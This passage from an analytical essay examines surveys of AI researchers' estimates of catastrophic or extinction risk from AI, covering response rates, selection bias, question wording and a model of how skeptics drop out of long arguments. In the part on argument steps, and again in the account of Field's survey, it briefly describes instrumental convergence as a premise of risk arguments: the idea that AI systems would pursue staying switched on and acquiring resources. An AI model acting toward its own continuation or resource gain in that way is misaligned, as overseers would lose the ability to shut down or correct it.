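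One objection to the survey is that a response rate of 15% is too low to trust. Grace replies that the rate is normal. Hamilton (2003) analyzed 199 surveys and found a median response rate of 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. Lilly did not accept this defense, and it is weak, because a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. But lilly's 60% threshold doesn't help either, because response rates predict bias poorly. With a rate this low, the replies alone place almost no limit on what the field as a whole believes. If the missing 85% would all have answered below 5%, only 9% of the field would be at or above 5%. If they would all have answered 5% or higher, the figure would be 94%.

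Lilly suggested writing to perhaps 4,000 people and offering each $100. Grace answered that she had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly doubted that the drop was more than chance.

### What people who had thought little about AI risk can show

Grace's favorite evidence against bias comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, where "a little" meant the topic had come up in conversation a few times. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", it was 9%. Grace argues that people who have barely considered an issue will not spend fifteen minutes on a survey because of it, so a 5% median among them means that highly concerned respondents are not the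 reason for the 5% overall.

The argument counts against the theory that enthusiasts inflated the result. It also applies to a milder version of the critics' theory, in which the missing 85% are less interested in the subject. Those people would resemble the respondents who had thought little about it, and the median would stay at 5%.

The comparison can't rule out selection among people who had thought little about the issue, because it includes only people who answered. Suppose 1,000 researchers have hardly considered the issue, and 450 of them would say 5% if asked and 550 would say 1%. If 20% of the first group and 14% of the second reply, the survey receives 90 answers of 5% and 77 of 1%. The median reply is 5%, but the median of all 1,000 is 1%. A pollster who looked only at replies from people who had thought little, as Grace did, would see the same 5% as in the whole sample and find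 nothing wrong.

Members of the second group might reply less often because they dislike speculation in general, even if they have no strong opinion on extinction and don't know that the survey will ask about it. A researcher who thinks it unscientific to guess about AI several decades ahead might delete an email about "the future of AI progress", and would probably have given a low probability, or none at all. Van Erven's complaint about speculation and Dietterich's remark that most respondents were not "performing a careful risk analysis" suggest that such attitudes exist among AI researchers, but nobody has measured whether they affect who replies. The effect could also be small, since people who dislike guessing might give a vague 5% as readily as 1%.

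Some of Grace's evidence, however, makes strong selection on opinions about extinction less likely. Very few people who had started the survey quit on reaching the extinction questions, and more should have if distaste for the subject were widespread. This is weaker evidence about a dislike of forecasting in general, because people who feel that way would have declined the invitation.

### How much selection would change the results

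Most of the debate had avoided putting a number on the bias, and Christiano asked lilly for one. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as others, the roughly 40% who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction would really be about 20%. He thought a ratio of three, or even two, was implausible for a survey presented as being about progress in AI. He argued that many traits affect whether a person answers an email, and that if each one doubled the response rate, their effects would interfere with one another, so most of the effects must be small. He expected a ratio of up to about 1.5 in either direction, similar to the largest demographic gaps in response rates, which would put the true figure between 30% and 50%.

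The selection-ratio formula gives the following true shares for three of the survey's results. A ratio of ⅔ means worried people were less likely to answer.

| Result among respondents | Ratio ⅔ | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% on an extremely bad outcome | 67% | 58% | 48% | 41% | 31% |
| At least 10% on an extremely bad outcome | 48% | 38% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| At least 10% on extinction through loss of control | 61% | 51% | 41% | 35% | 26% |

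A selection ratio of three would more than halve the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but that would still leave a sixth of the field. About 1,020 people gave at least 10%, so the share would be 5.5% of everyone with a working address even if every nonrespondent would have said zero. That is enough to test the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which was one of Grace's purposes.

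The median is much easier to shift. Since 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, the true median falls below 5% once people at or above 5% are more than about 1.4 times as likely to answer as people below it (0.578 ÷ 0.422). With an overall response rate of 15%, about 17% of the first group and 13% of the second would have answered. Differences of this size do occur. In the same survey, about 9% of industry researchers answered, compared with more than 15% of everyone else, although that difference followed employment and not opinion. Christiano's upper guess of 1.5 for the ratio would put the median below 5%.

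If researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more were 1.4 times as likely to reply as those who put it lower, the corrected median would be one of the highest answers below 5%, not zero. At least 64% of respondents gave a chance above zero, so if everyone under 5% was equally likely to reply, the median would stay above zero until the ratio reached about 1.9. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the typical AI researcher sees some risk of catastrophe, but the survey can't show whether the typical figure is 5% or 2%.

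The 10% median for extinction through loss of control is even more fragile. Only 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median among all invited researchers would be below 10% if people with those views were more than 1.06 times as likely to respond as the others. Nonresponse could also affect comparisons between editions. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Researchers may have become less worried, but the same fall would appear if nobody had changed their mind and the ratio of response rates between more and less worried researchers had been 1.5 times higher in 2022 than in 2023. Respondents from the two original conferences held much the same views as the rest of the 2023 sample, so the wider pool of venues does not explain the fall.

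Selection can be much stronger when people know the subject in advance, which probably helps explain the high estimates at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. AI Impacts emailed people about the future of AI progress, so they did not first have to choose to attend an event about extinction. This is the best reason to expect a much smaller ratio for AI Impacts.

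The reasons people gave for refusing are another check on the median. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take the survey a link to explain why, and twelve people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said they refused partly because they did not want such research to lead to campaigns to slow AI down or to attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace inferred that something like 10% of nonrespondents might stay away because of their opinions. She thought even that unlikely, and said that the effect would be small anyway.

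If 10% of the roughly 15,700 nonrespondents in 2023 were dismissive refusers who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share answering 5% or more would drop from 57.8% to 52.9%. The median would still be 5%, as Grace says. It would fall below 5% if about 16% of nonrespondents, some 2,500 people, were dismissive refusers. The poll's result was close to that, at two out of twelve (17%), but a sample of twelve is far too small to tell 10% from 16%. Even if the twelve were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 48%, and people who explain a refusal are probably more opinionated than those who delete the email.

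The two kinds of selection can also add up. If 10% of nonrespondents were dismissive refusers, a ratio of only 1.14 among everyone else would bring the median below 5%. For the question about loss of control, if 3% of nonrespondents were dismissive refusers, that alone would be enough to bring the median below 10%.

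## Other surveys of AI experts and the people they missed

AI Impacts could look up the employers and citation counts of researchers who did not answer its 2023 survey, but not their opinions. The obvious way to learn those opinions is to ask again, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had tried a decade earlier in the survey that Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer.

### Asking the people who had not answered

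In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. One question asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives the results by group:

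| Group | Replies | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% |

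Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences in the top two rows, so those participants knew who was writing to them. They received 36% of the invitations but sent 68% of the replies, and they were far more worried than the other two groups. The mean over all replies was 18%. If every group had replied at the same rate, it would have been about 12%. (Neither figure describes AI experts in general. In the 12% version, nearly half the weight would fall on the Greek association.)

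Weighting can correct that imbalance, but it can't correct for doubters within a group replying less often. Müller and Bostrom suspected that people who thought human-level machines unlikely, or the whole idea confused, would not reply. Their letter asked people to respond even if they considered the survey "futile or misguided". Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, told them it was "a waste of time".

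Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors. They pressed them by personal email to answer, explaining that this would help measure bias, and three did. They left out the general intelligence conferences because that group already seemed biased in the opposite direction. They left out the Greek association because they had invited its members through a mailing list and could not tell who had replied.

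The two new replies from the most-cited authors gave an average date of about 2025 for a 50% chance of human-level machines. The median among colleagues who had answered the first time was 2050. The one new reply from the philosophy conference gave dates earlier than that group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected later dates, but warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

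The follow-up is too small to give much support even to that mild conclusion. If half of the most-cited authors who ignored the survey expected later dates than the group's median, two of them picked at random would both expect earlier dates one time in four. And these two were not picked at random, since 25 of the 28 people did not reply. That 11% response rate was about a third of the original survey's, and anyone who felt as Dreyfus did had probably now declined twice. Those who did reply were more likely to have been busy the first time than opposed.

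Müller and Bostrom also compared the three follow-up replies only on their forecasts of when human-level machines would arrive. A person can expect such machines soon and still think them harmless, so the comparison gives almost no evidence about whether nonrespondents were less worried.

### A survey in which 3% named existential risk

The largest survey of AI researchers seems at first to contradict the AI Impacts results. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the online archive arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 they emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The group they sampled from is broader than that of AI Impacts. It includes scientists who use AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, so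 Margaret Mitchell's complaint about missing ethics researchers applies to it less.

Of the people invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analyzed the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had ticked the consent box. The response rate is 7.6%, 5.3% or 4.3%, depending on what counts as a response. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, using an AAPOR formula that includes partly completed surveys, but their findings come from the 4.3% whose answers they analyzed. The 7.6% figure is the fairest comparison with AI Impacts' 15%, since both include people who did not finish. Unlike AI Impacts, the London team did not pay participants, and it sent only two reminders, which may explain part of the difference.

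The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, or about 126. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

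The team's own article for a wider audience, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey question can't support that answer, because it asked people for their single greatest worry, and people can be concerned about something without putting it first. Suppose every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance and also thought it nearly certain that AI would spread false information. Many would name misinformation, because it is already happening. The median probability of extinction would then be 5%, while perhaps nobody would name extinction. The 3.4% and 5% figures also measure different things, since the first is a share of people and the second is the probability a typical person gives.

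The size of each share also depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. They used 51 categories, and even the most common worry reached only 10.6%. Existential risk came up about a third as often. The coders counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. Merging categories also raises the shares of other worries. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

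Nonresponse is unlikely to have hidden a large group of AI researchers whose greatest worry in 2024 was extinction. If people who would name existential risk had been only a third as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 9.5%. If they had been three times as likely, it would be 1.2%. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection occurred but do not estimate how much. Any plausible amount would still leave the share small, but the survey does not show how many researchers gave extinction a 5% chance.

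Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Someone could think the benefits are greater and still see a 5% chance of disaster. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

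O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters. They say this hides how uncertain and varied opinion in the field is. The criticism is reasonable, and an open question does reveal worries that no pollster would have listed. But finding out whether researchers think extinction is likely requires asking them about likelihood.

### Who was invited and who answered

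Surveys differ most visibly in whom they invite. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 2,652 authors who had published at the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. Of these, 524 (20%) replied. The median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance, compared with 5% in both of those AI Impacts surveys.

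Respondents to the 2019 survey had lower h-indexes (fewer heavily cited papers) than nonrespondents and were more likely to work in universities. AI Impacts later found the same two patterns, but they barely affected its results. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of "concerning levels of response bias" in the traits they could compare.

Such gaps in seniority don't explain why the median was 2% in one survey and 5% in the others. The definition of the machines may have contributed. Most respondents in 2019 read about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while AI Impacts asks about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But the difference between the medians may need little explanation, because 2% and 5% are both popular round answers and a modest selection ratio can move a median from one to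 the other. Zhang and colleagues describe their results on the impact of such machines as consistent with the 2016 results.

Surveys of people who work on the dangers of AI produce much higher estimates of risk. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people at organizations concerned with long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. The number invited is approximate because staff at several organizations passed the survey on. At OpenAI, for example, an employee posted it in a channel with 85 members and asked only those in the survey's target group to reply. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median was 30% for the same outcome resulting from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

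Bensinger had expected even more agreement than he found. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five named organizations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his first question. Among respondents who named one of those organizations and did technical safety or strategy research, 11 of 19 (58%) did. He thought opinion might have shifted since he first made the prediction in 2017. For nonresponse alone to explain the gap, researchers who gave the claim more than a 10% chance would have had to be about a third as likely to respond as the others. That is hard to believe of a group invited by a colleague who shared their concern. A simpler explanation is that Bensinger, who was deep inside the field, overestimated how much it agreed.

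Another survey, restricted to people working on AI safety and governance, found a median estimate of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The respondents had chosen careers in reducing this risk, so the 10% cannot be an estimate for AI researchers in general. The survey is more useful as evidence that people worried about AI risk disagree about its size, since some of them gave probabilities as low as many skeptics would.

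Two other surveys, both summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, asked experts about AI but did not ask them for a probability of extinction. In one, 76% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the other, Pew Research Center found that 1,013 people it described as AI experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation.

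| Survey | People invited | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, two of them from the organizers' own conferences | 170 of 549 (31%) | Mean of 18% for an extremely bad outcome |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | All authors at two machine learning conferences | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | Median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome |
| Bensinger, 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 of about 117 (38%) | Medians of 20% and 30% for a drastically worse future |
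| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and a journal | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | Median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Random sample of authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 to 7,595 of 99,516 (4.3–7.6%) | 3.4% of written answers named existential risk |
| AAAI | Members of the association | 475 | 76% doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI |
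| Pew | People described as AI experts | 1,013 | More optimistic than the public |

Across these surveys, the response rate did not predict how worried the respondents were. Bensinger got the highest rate and the highest probabilities, but he invited people who work on AI risk for a living, and the probabilities would probably have been high even if all 117 had answered. The figures for each group show that unequal response inflated the Müller and Bostrom average. For the other surveys, nobody has shown that nonresponse moved the result far in either direction.

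### What the question asked for

The wording of a question can change a headline even if the same people answer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. That sounds far more alarming than a median of 5% for extinction, but the organizers' examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A researcher who thinks a $100 billion loss quite likely and human extinction absurd could agree with all 18 estimates.

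Bensinger's question also covered much more than extinction. One respondent pointed out that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been might still be far better than the present, and gave 20% as a compromise between that reading and a disastrous one. So some of the gap between Bensinger's 20% and the 2% that Zhang and colleagues found comes from the question's wording, and adjusting for who answered would not remove that part.

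Surveys are even harder to compare when they offer words instead of numbers as answers. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Someone who would have written 1% might have chosen "negligible" as readily as someone who would have written zero.

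Even logically equivalent versions of a question can produce different answers. Zhang and colleagues asked some researchers how likely human-level machines were within 10, 20 and 50 years. They asked others in how many years such machines would become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. A person with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both, but researchers who received the second version gave timelines 57% shorter. When Zhang and colleagues analyzed the respondents' backgrounds and the survey's features together, the version of the question was the only significant predictor of people's timelines. AI Impacts has seen similar effects, so it asks about several topics in more than one way.

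In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues reported that changing the answer format moved estimates of the chance of extinction by a factor of almost a million. A millionfold drop would turn 5% into one in 20 million. One likely reason for the effect is that people who must answer in percent choose round numbers, and the smallest round number above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is about as likely as winning a lottery has to type a row of zeros after the decimal point or enter 0%, which implies a certainty they may not feel.

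Selection cannot have as large an effect as changing the answer format, because it can only move the median among the answers that people in the field would give to the same question. A different format changes the answers themselves, so a person who said 5% can be counted as a skeptic without changing their beliefs. AI Impacts found much smaller differences between its own versions of the extinction question, but it varied the wording and always asked for a probability on the same scale. Those results don't show how AI researchers would respond to a format suited to very small probabilities.

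Reporting mistakes also make headlines differ. The 2016 AI Impacts survey had 352 respondents, and the median respondent gave an extremely catastrophic outcome a 5% chance. Astral Codex Ten, which rightly warns that skeptics may have ignored the early surveys, describes it as a survey of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". This makes it look as if only one in twenty experts was worried, when at least half of the respondents gave the risk a 5% chance or more.

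### More than half for slowing or stopping

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The article presents this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

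The nearest earlier figure comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The Decoder reports that about 35% of respondents wanted AI to develop more slowly, 27% were content with the current pace, and the rest wanted it to go faster. Three times as many respondents wanted "much faster" progress as "much slower". A rise from 35% to more than half in three years would be a large change of opinion.

However, the questions differed. The 2023 options ranged from "much slower" to "much faster" and concerned AI as a whole. A researcher who wants companies to slow down on the most capable systems but hopes for faster progress in medical AI could be in the 2026 majority without having been in the 35% in 2023.

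Differences in recruitment could produce the same rise. If the organizers drew on people who work on AI safety, a majority for slowing down would be unsurprising and weak evidence about the field. If they wrote to conference authors, the result depends partly on who chose to answer. A field in which 35% want to slow down will appear evenly split if those people are about 1.9 times as likely to answer as everyone else. That ratio is higher than the 1.5 Paul Christiano thought plausible for the AI Impacts survey, but an invitation that mentioned catastrophe or a pause might well produce it.

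Researchers may also have changed their minds, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. The best way to find out is to ask the same people the same question twice, as Zhang and colleagues did with forecasts of when human-level machines would arrive. The date by which respondents gave such machines a 50% chance of arriving barely changed between the separate 2016 and 2019 samples, from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 people whose answers the researchers could match across both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076, although a shift that size could be chance in so small a group.

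Surveying the same people again does not eliminate nonresponse either. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and heard back from 84. Of those who did not reply, 29% had first degrees from Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. In the main 2019 sample, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level machines much sooner than those educated in North America.

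## How skeptics drop out of a long argument

Skeptics can drop out at any step of a long argument, and the case for catastrophe from AI has many steps. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several that worried people rely on. One is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Another, called instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Others concern what future AI systems will be able to do. The commenter thinks people in AI safety underestimate how much these arguments rest on judgment instead of measurement, and how misleading this becomes if only the convinced keep listening.

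### Ten steps that most people accept

The economist Philip Trammell described this process in a blog post quoted at length in the LessWrong post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). People come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, and hear a first round of arguments for it. Those who find the arguments too weak drop out, while those who find them promising say what still bothers them and hear a second round from a believer. The process repeats, so the later rounds reach only people who found the earlier ones promising.

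Suppose 10,000 people start on an argument with ten steps. At each step, 80% of those listening accept it and the rest leave.

| Step | People who hear it | People who leave | Share of hearers who go on to accept all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 11% |
| 2 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 13% |
| 5 | 4,096 | 819 | 26% |
| 8 | 2,097 | 419 | 51% |
| 9 | 1,678 | 336 | 64% |
| 10 | 1,342 | 268 | 80% |

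In the end, 1,342 people have heard the whole argument and 1,074 of them accept it, so believers can truthfully report that 80% of those who fully engaged with the case agree with it. If all 10,000 people had listened to the end, only 11% would have accepted every step. The selection ratio is about 33, because every believer heard the whole argument but only 268 of the other 8,926 people (3%) did. Paul Christiano expected a ratio of at most about 1.5 in the AI Impacts survey.

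Agreement also appears higher when people must hear more of the argument to count as having engaged with it. Believers make up about a quarter of the people who reached at least the fifth step, and are a majority only among those who reached at least the eighth.

Trammell found a second effect more disturbing. Of the 6,400 people who heard the third step, 5,120 did not share the objection of those who left there. The same is true at every other step, so believers can go through the skeptics one at a time and find that most informed people reject each one's reason. Yet 89% of the 10,000 would object at some step. The skeptics also don't look like a united camp, since a person who left at the third step accepted the first two and thinks the people who left at those steps were wrong.

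In Trammell's account, how compelling an argument seems to a listener is its true strength plus a random error that averages zero. Suppose people stay whenever a step seems stronger than zero, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A step with a true strength of 0.84 then keeps 80% of its listeners. Those who stay rate it 1.19 on average, because the people with large negative errors have left. Those who leave rate it −0.56 on average. In an argument with ten such steps, believers therefore overrate every step by an average of 0.35, while skeptics underrate the step at which they left by an average of 1.40.

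If the errors at each step are independent, this process cannot produce a majority of believers when the steps are weak. If every step had a true strength of −0.25, for example, about 40% of listeners would accept each one, and believers would still be a minority of the few who reached the end.

But the same person may well err in the same direction from step to step, since some people enjoy long theoretical arguments and others distrust them. Suppose half of the 10,000 people have a 95% chance of accepting each step and the other half have a 65% chance. The first step still persuades 80%. This time 3,255 people reach the last step. Of these, 97% come from the receptive half, and 94% accept the last step. Only 31% of the original 10,000 would accept the whole argument. Agreement rises from 80% at the first step to 94% at the last, even though the last step is no better than the first.

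### Replies to the model

A sound argument can produce the same numbers. If all ten steps are true and each listener has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, 1,342 people will again reach the last step, and 89% of the 10,000 will end up wrong. Noosphere89 adds that in some fields a few exceptional people contribute far more than everyone else. A small, insular group may therefore have understood something that others missed, or it may be the product of selection, and outsiders will find it very hard to tell which.

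The model therefore can't show that worries about AI are mistaken. Believers could be right about AI and still overestimate how many colleagues would agree after hearing the full case, which is enough for a false consensus.

Another reply is to judge critics by the quality of what they write. In the comments on the post, the user Raemon recalled being wary of arguments for AI risk at first, because they were complicated and a clever arguer might make a false claim convincing. Over four years Raemon read critics' replies, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, and concluded that many critics did not seem to understand the main points. Raemon has since found critics who engage with most of those points, but still finds their counterarguments unconvincing. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies count in favor of the worried side, but thought selection was so strong that arguments could provide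 only limited evidence.

Trammell's process would also produce bad replies. A critic who stopped at the third step can't say much about the eighth, which a believer may consider the main point. It would be fairer to judge critics on their objection to the step where they stopped. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes that easier by collecting and evaluating arguments that critics have made in popular media. Many of these appeared in opinion pieces, blog posts and social media posts. These formats leave little room to answer ten steps, so a short reply is poor evidence of how much its author has read.

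In a Twitter thread that Noosphere89 copied into the discussion, a user called 1a3orn argued that a bad early step can protect the rest of an argument from criticism. Scam emails work similarly: an implausible story puts off skeptical readers and leaves only the people likely to pay. Suppose only 30% of the 10,000 accepted the first step, and 80% accepted each of the others as before. Only 2,597 people would object to a later step, down from 6,926, even though those steps would be no better. Believers would still be 80% of those who heard everything. According to 1a3orn, an abrasive leader can have the same effect by discouraging critics from reading on, and nobody has to intend it, because groups that lose their critics early face fewer challenges later.

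Charlie Steiner suggested in a comment on the post that people might hear parts of the whole case at different rates and eventually get fed up with all of it, rather than stopping at a particular step. He thought this would make little difference. He is right about the main result, since the people who have heard the most would still mostly be believers. But it would weaken the second effect, because someone who is fed up in general has no single objection for believers to dismiss.

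Leaving early can also be sensible. Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* observes that false theories in medicine and history can sound very convincing to anyone who isn't an expert in that exact subject. In Trammell's terms, outsiders make such large errors in judging arguments that finding one compelling tells them little about its true strength. If they know this, they have good reason to stop listening even when they can't find a flaw.

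Some researchers are wary before they hear any argument. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares academics' suspicion of AI safety to what people feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A researcher who feels this way might drop out at the first step of an argument, however good that step is.

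### Evidence that could separate the explanations

People worried about AI risk often think skeptics would change their minds if they heard the rest of the case. Trammell's model also allows for the possibility that most skeptics would still reject some step after hearing everything. Either way, people who know the arguments well will be more worried than people who don't, so comparing the two groups cannot show which explanation is right. Taking randomly chosen people through the whole case and seeing how many accept it would be more informative. Paying committed skeptics to stay to the end would also help.

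Researchers could also ask for a verdict on each step separately, so that someone who rejects the first still gives an opinion on the second. Vael Gates did something similar in interviews with around 100 AI experts that began in 2022. According to *Predicting Research Interest in AI Alignment*, the interviewer described the problem of aligning AI with human aims and asked whether the argument seemed valid, then did the same for the idea that AI systems would have incentives to pursue certain subgoals. The combined answers gave a measure of sympathy with the case for AI risk. With more steps, such interviews could show whether skeptics mostly reject the same one, which would suggest that step is weak, or reject different ones, as in Trammell's example.

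### What skeptics know about AI safety

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, shows the pattern that both explanations predict. He emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 responded. He asked how well they knew several concepts from AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" (correlation −0.23). Field also asked about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

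Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between familiarity and opinion is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion, and safety researchers may have produced most of that correlation. They made up about 9% of respondents, and most had taken part in an AI safety fellowship. On the five-point scale for whether risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on familiarity than everyone else, they would produce a correlation of about −0.18 even if familiarity made no difference among the others.

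People may worry because they have learned about instrumental convergence, or they may have learned about it because they were already worried. Skeptics could also point to a gap in knowledge, since Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Field acknowledges that self-selection could affect the comparison too. The response rate was 10%, and well-read skeptics may have been especially likely to ignore the email.

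The survey also included a small experiment. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The passages were a text by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy and, as a baseline, a news story that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the shift could have been due to chance, and even Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the news story.

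Field sees this as a sign that experts have settled worldviews. But each passage took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people went on to the final third of the survey, about 22 per passage, so only a large effect would have stood out. The other 24 people, 22% of the sample, had dropped out by then. If some of them quit because the readings irritated them, the survey lost skeptics in the way Trammell describes. One person who commented called the reading "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to forecasting from trends on a graph, which is an early step in many arguments about AI.

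### An audience that came to listen

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* studied how a longer discussion, held at Harvard in March 2026, affected people who had chosen to hear the case. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

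About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The less people already knew about the subject, the more their estimates tended to rise:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
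|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These results are some evidence that exposure persuades newcomers, at least for an evening, but much weaker evidence about skeptics. The audience heard one advocate, and some people may have felt social pressure to agree even in an anonymous poll. The median person in the room also already saw roughly even odds of catastrophe. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people out of ten, so it could easily be chance.

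Before the lecture, audience members who knew more about the subject did not give higher estimates than those who knew less, although Trammell's model, applied to the general public, predicts that they would. This is probably because the lecture's title had already put off most doubters, including those who knew nothing about the subject, so a comparison within the audience would miss them.

Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. Some may have left because the talk did not convince them, but their absence can't have changed the result much. If none of the 40 had changed their estimates, counting them would have made the average rise 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

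### Paying both sides to keep talking

The best evidence about what happens when skeptics hear the full case comes from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute called it an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it in full.

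The 11 skeptics had all given less than a 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 in an earlier forecasting tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in that tournament had moved neither side much. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, and two were experts in a relevant field. The institute also recruited 11 worried participants whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and looked for people who could explain the case for concern clearly.

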